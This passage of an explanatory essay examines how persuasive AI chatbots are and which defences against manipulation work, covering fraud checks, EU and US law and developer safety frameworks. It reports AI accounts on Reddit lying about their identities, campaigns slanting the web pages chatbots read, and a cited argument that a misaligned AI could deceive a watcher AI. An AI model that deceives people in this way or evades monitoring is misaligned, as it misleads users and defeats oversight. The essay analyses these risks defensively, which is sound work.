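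The cost of reaching people also limits what cheap software can do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* separates receiving a message from accepting it, and includes the cost of both. Simon gives its estimate as $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded by a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A million dollars spent on chatbots would persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people, instead of 10,000. This advantage is real but much smaller than the price of the software alone would suggest.

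Tadepalli offers two more reasons for the gap. People who volunteer for a study may not hold their views strongly, and they tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. The first has some support. The chatbots moved committed Trump and Harris supporters by roughly 4 and 2 points, whereas chatbots in the British experiments moved people by 10 points or more on policies that many had probably thought little about. But the models and questions also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

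Competing messages could also hide persuasion without preventing it. If AI persuades 1 percent of voters to switch from one party to another, and another 1 percent to switch the opposite way, the election result stays the same even though 2 percent of voters have changed their minds.

### Influence that leaves little evidence

Researchers at the University of Zurich came close to measuring AI persuasion in real-world conditions by secretly running AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts were better at changing minds than about 98 percent of real users. The same model had reached only about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, where paid raters judged arguments of the same kind.

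The accounts also lied about who they were: one claimed to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor. An ethical experiment can't let a model do this, so laboratory results may understate what an unscrupulous person could achieve. But people visit that forum because they are willing to be persuaded, and the researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects, and guesses that AI's overall ability to persuade is somewhere between an ordinary person's and an ordinary professional's. He says the question is surprisingly hard to answer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives a general reason why. Organisations are adding AI to already complicated processes, so it is hard to trace a change in the outcome back to the AI.

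The evidence from covert campaigns is flawed for a simpler reason, because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, not any that fooled everyone. Similarly, Tadepalli doubts that anonymous bot accounts have ever changed anyone's mind, but someone persuaded by a convincing bot would remember talking to a human stranger.

The attention problem also disappears when people go to the chatbot themselves. According to Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, 900 million people talk to one every week. Campaigns have noticed this. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), the chief technology officer of a group that supports liberal candidates says they have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. A candidate for a transport board near Denver found that chatbots didn't recognise the race he was in, so he arranged profiles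 for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website.

That was a public service, but a campaign could use the same route to plant a slanted account on the websites that chatbots read. A voter who then asked a chatbot about the race would give the answer her full attention and have no reason to connect it with the campaign.

The lack of visible mass persuasion is fairly good evidence that strangers using chatbots to persuade people struggle to reach them. It is much weaker evidence about the chatbots people already consult, because nobody outside the companies that run them sees enough of those conversations to know what effect they have.

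### Checks that work on someone who has been fooled

When the thief posing as a bank employee phones the retired teacher, her best protection is to hang up and ring the number on her card. This procedural defence works because the thief controls what she hears during his call but not who answers that number, however persuasive he is.

The fraudster's best move is to stop the victim from calling her bank, or to redirect the call. He might offer to transfer her to "the bank" himself. On some older landlines, he could keep the line open by not hanging up, so that when she dialled her bank she reached him again. Many British banks now share a short number, 159, which customers can remember without looking it up.

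A question about shared knowledge can also expose an impersonator. In 2024, a Ferrari executive got a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up.

The engineering firm Arup was less lucky that year. An employee in Hong Kong received an email about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. He then joined a video meeting where fake versions of the finance chief and several colleagues confirmed the request, and he sent about HK$200 million ($25 million) to the thieves. He had recognised the tactic in the email, but dropped his suspicion when the meeting repeated it more convincingly.

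Requiring a second person's approval protects against manipulation if that person judges the request independently. Suppose a fraudster can persuade one employee in 20. If he has to persuade two employees independently, he succeeds once in 400 attempts. But if the first employee assures the second that the finance chief has confirmed everything, the second approval adds very little protection.

Some checks don't depend on the person's judgement. In 2019, Google reported how often different second login steps stopped people with stolen passwords from getting into accounts.

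| Second step | Mass phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Physical security key | 100% | 100% |

A fraudulent caller can talk victims into reading out a code or approving a prompt. A security key checks the website's address and won't work on a false one, so even a user who believes everything the fraudster says can't give him what he needs. The figures are Google's own, and people who choose to use a security key are probably careful in other ways. Still, the figures contrast sharply with the result of the phishing lessons at the Californian medical centre, which lowered clicking by 1.7 percentage points.

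None of these checks depends on knowing the tactic, so most of them should also work against one that nobody has seen before.

| Defence | Why it could stop a novel tactic | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | The manipulator can't answer the call | He persuades her not to make it |
| Delaying a payment | Others have time to intervene, and her feelings may change | Her trust in him outlasts the delay |
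| Second approval | He must persuade someone else too | Both people rely on the same false source |
| Security key | The key doesn't respond to persuasion | He asks for something other than a login |
| Reimbursement | The refund doesn't depend on the method | The thief still has the money |

### Making banks pay

British banks call it authorised push payment fraud when the victim makes the transfer herself, as the teacher would. Banks could once refuse to refund many of these victims on the grounds that they had agreed to the payment. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most of them, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half.

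Splitting the cost gives each bank a reason to act on what only it can see, and neither has to know what the caller said. The teacher's bank knows that she has never sent £20,000 to a stranger. The receiving bank knows that a student's account, opened last month, has just received £20,000 and is about to send it abroad.

Since the end of October 2024, banks have also been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. But if a fraudster has spent a month befriending the teacher, the delay may simply make her annoyed with the bank.

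UK Finance, the banks' trade association, publishes the number of cases and the losses. The last column is the losses divided by the cases.

| Year | Cases | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 195,996 | £583.2 million | £2,976 |
| 2022 | 207,372 | £485.2 million | £2,340 |
| 2023 | 232,429 | £459.7 million | £1,978 |
| 2024 | 185,733 | £450.7 million | £2,427 |

Losses fell by 23 percent over three years, even as language models became far better at writing scams and losses reported to the FBI rose steeply. This suggests that better AI need not lead to greater losses. But the refund rule and the longer delays can't have caused most of the fall, which came before them. Many banks had already been following a voluntary refund code since 2019 and had begun checking that the name on an account matched the name the customer typed. The figures don't separate the effects of these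 measures. Losses then rose by 12 percent in the first half of 2025, although the number of cases fell.

In the early months of the refund rule, victims got back about 88 percent of the money it covered, according to the payments regulator. The number of cases has been falling, so there is no sign that customers have become careless because they expect refunds, as some people had feared, though it would take longer to be sure.

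The rule doesn't cover payments sent abroad, or cryptocurrency that the victim moved into her own account and later lost. A fraudster therefore has a reason to add a step that avoids the rule, but he must also persuade the victim to take it.

### When there is nothing to check

Procedural defences work on an event, such as a payment or a login, and they need something the manipulator doesn't control to check it against. A change of opinion like the teacher's provides neither, because there is no transaction to delay for 72 hours and no known number she can ring to find out whether her belief about immigration is correct.

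One protection in elections is the secret ballot, which guards voters against bribery and threats because nobody can confirm how they voted. It doesn't protect a voter who sincerely prefers a candidate because a chatbot misled her.

Protecting people is harder still when a chatbot offers companionship. A partner at Vector Political described to CBS News a woman who talked to a campaign's chatbot for 30 to 45 minutes, then told it how she had come to terms with her parents' racism. She wrote that she had never told anyone else. The chatbot had said at the start that it was a "digital assistant", so she knew she was talking to software. But campaigns can receive full transcripts of these conversations, and she may not have been thinking about who might read hers. A cooling-off period would not have helped, because it would have started after she had told her story.

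Advice falls in between, because it may lead to a decision that someone can delay. Since 2023, for example, British firms that sell cryptocurrency have had to make new customers wait 24 hours before they can invest. The teacher could make it a rule to ask someone who earns nothing from her choice before she moves her savings. But she is unlikely to follow such a rule every time a chatbot advises her about her sister.

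It also matters who runs the adviser. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) imagines a nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her burnout, her divorce and her debts. When the short-staffed hospital offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, she asks the chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot could use what she has told it to choose an argument that would work on her, and the hospital that runs it wants her to say yes. Human professions have rules for such conflicts of interest. A similar rule could forbid an employer's chatbot from advising on pay and shifts, which would protect the nurse even if she would have found its arguments entirely convincing.

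### What the law forbids

European law has the most direct rule against manipulation by AI. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
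2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The law doesn't require anyone to have recognised the technique, so the ban could in principle cover a novel tactic. A company whose system distorts people's behaviour can't escape the ban merely by saying it didn't mean to. A separate clause forbids systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, though it also requires significant harm.

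That requirement leaves out much of the influence in the experiments. A shopper who chooses one good book over another is hardly harmed. A chatbot that talked the teacher out of her life savings would clearly cause significant harm, but fraud was already illegal. If a chatbot tells thousands of people that they owe nobody an apology, the total harm may be large, but a regulator would have to show that it was significant and that those people would otherwise have apologised. A randomised comparison between two versions of the chatbot could show a difference in what people did, but not which people had been harmed.

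Most of Article 50, which contains the Act's transparency duties, has applied since 2 August 2026. Developers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people or events) must disclose that the content is artificial. The same rule applies to AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

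Developers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. They postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by much longer, but didn't delay the requirement to tell people that they are talking to AI.

These duties may help people identify a cloned voice or a false photograph, but they are unlikely to do much to limit persuasion by a chatbot that says it is AI. The American voters in the election experiment knew they were talking to AI and changed their views anyway, and labels did not detectably change the effect of written policy messages. The duties also don't require a chatbot to reveal that somebody has told it to favour a fund. Older consumer law may require that in some cases, since it forbids hidden advertising.

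American rules are less extensive. CBS News reports that most states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with AI. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Operators must also remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to AI and should take a break.

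### What developers have promised

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a danger that could become severe enough to need special safeguards. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

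In experiments with 10,101 people, the company tried to measure what the threshold describes. The experiments measured people's choices as well as counting cues, so they could detect the effect of a novel tactic. However, their averages could hide a model that exploited only a few users.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The first version, published in December 2023, had listed it as one of four dangers, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI acting on its own. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

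The revised framework focuses on harms that are severe, measurable and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI's examples of severe harm include thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits these criteria badly because its effects are usually gradual and hard to trace. That is a reasonable argument for excluding it from a framework for catastrophes, but the exclusion means that no level of persuasive ability will by itself trigger the framework's safeguards.

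A ban on campaign use works only on customers OpenAI can catch, and a campaign can run its chatbot on someone else's model. The ban also doesn't stop candidates from changing the web pages that ChatGPT reads. If AI turns out to persuade people mostly through many small slants in everyday answers, neither company's policy is well suited to stopping it.

### Software that watches for manipulation

People who can't recognise manipulation might use software that can. Scam detection is the most advanced case, because the signs of a scam are roughly known. Heiding and colleagues, who measured clicks on AI-written phishing emails, also asked several models to identify such emails. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught about 97 percent in a set of a few hundred and raised no false alarms. Models did much worse in Pi and colleagues' simulated conversations, where the manipulation was gradual and each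 message seemed considerate.

Google offers a scam detector for calls on its Pixel phones. A small model on the phone analyses the conversation and warns the user if it resembles a scam, for example when a supposed bank employee demands an urgent transfer. The warning comes during the call, when the user has the least attention to spare. But the detector is off by default, and there is little published evidence on whether such warnings save people money. A fraudster could also tell the user in advance to expect the warning and offer an innocent explanation for it.

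Some AI safety researchers have proposed a more ambitious use of AI, which is to look for weaknesses in human judgement before anyone exploits them. It would work roughly like this:

1. Researchers train one model to persuade volunteers of both true and false statements.
2. A second model studies what worked and describes each technique clearly enough for a person to check whether a text contains it.
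3. Researchers train people, and simple detection programs, to recognise the techniques.
4. They repeat the process with each new generation of models, and never release the persuader.

Searching for manipulation tactics in the laboratory is the most direct answer to the problem of novel tactics, because it would identify a tactic before people met it elsewhere. Companies similarly pay hackers to find flaws in their software. The search could also reveal which techniques are more common in lies than in honest argument, although where lies are rare, finding one such technique in a message would be weak evidence that the message is a lie.

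The method has trouble with tactics that work on only one subject. A trick that depends on how pensions are taxed won't appear in an exercise about history. Researchers also need to know which statements are false before they can say someone has been deceived. They know this for arithmetic and for many facts about the past, but not for most questions in ethics or politics, where a mistaken argument may look much like a sound one. The second step fails if a technique is too complicated for anyone to recognise even after an explanation.

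Publishing a list of manipulation methods that work on people would help train the public to recognise them, but it would also help fraudsters and governments use them. Medical researchers have had a similar dispute over whether to make viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them. A company could avoid part of the problem by keeping the list secret and distributing a program that detects the methods, although criminals could test their messages against the program until one got through.

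The teacher would also have to trust whoever runs the detector. The company that sells her a chatbot has little reason to tell her that its answers favour a sponsor. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that having one AI watch another doesn't obviously solve the problem, even if the two don't secretly cooperate, because the watcher may not be able to catch the other's lies. The forum essay *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that even if an AI is safe in a narrow sense, its persuasive ability could do harm because people lack the wisdom to use it well. Someone might ask her AI guardian to block everything that could weaken her political beliefs, and it would comply.

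The less a guardian program can do, the less its user has to trust it. One that reads all the teacher's messages and tells her what to believe about them would be well placed to manipulate her. If it can only hold a large payment until her daughter approves it, the worst it can do is make her wait, even if the program is wrong or dishonest.
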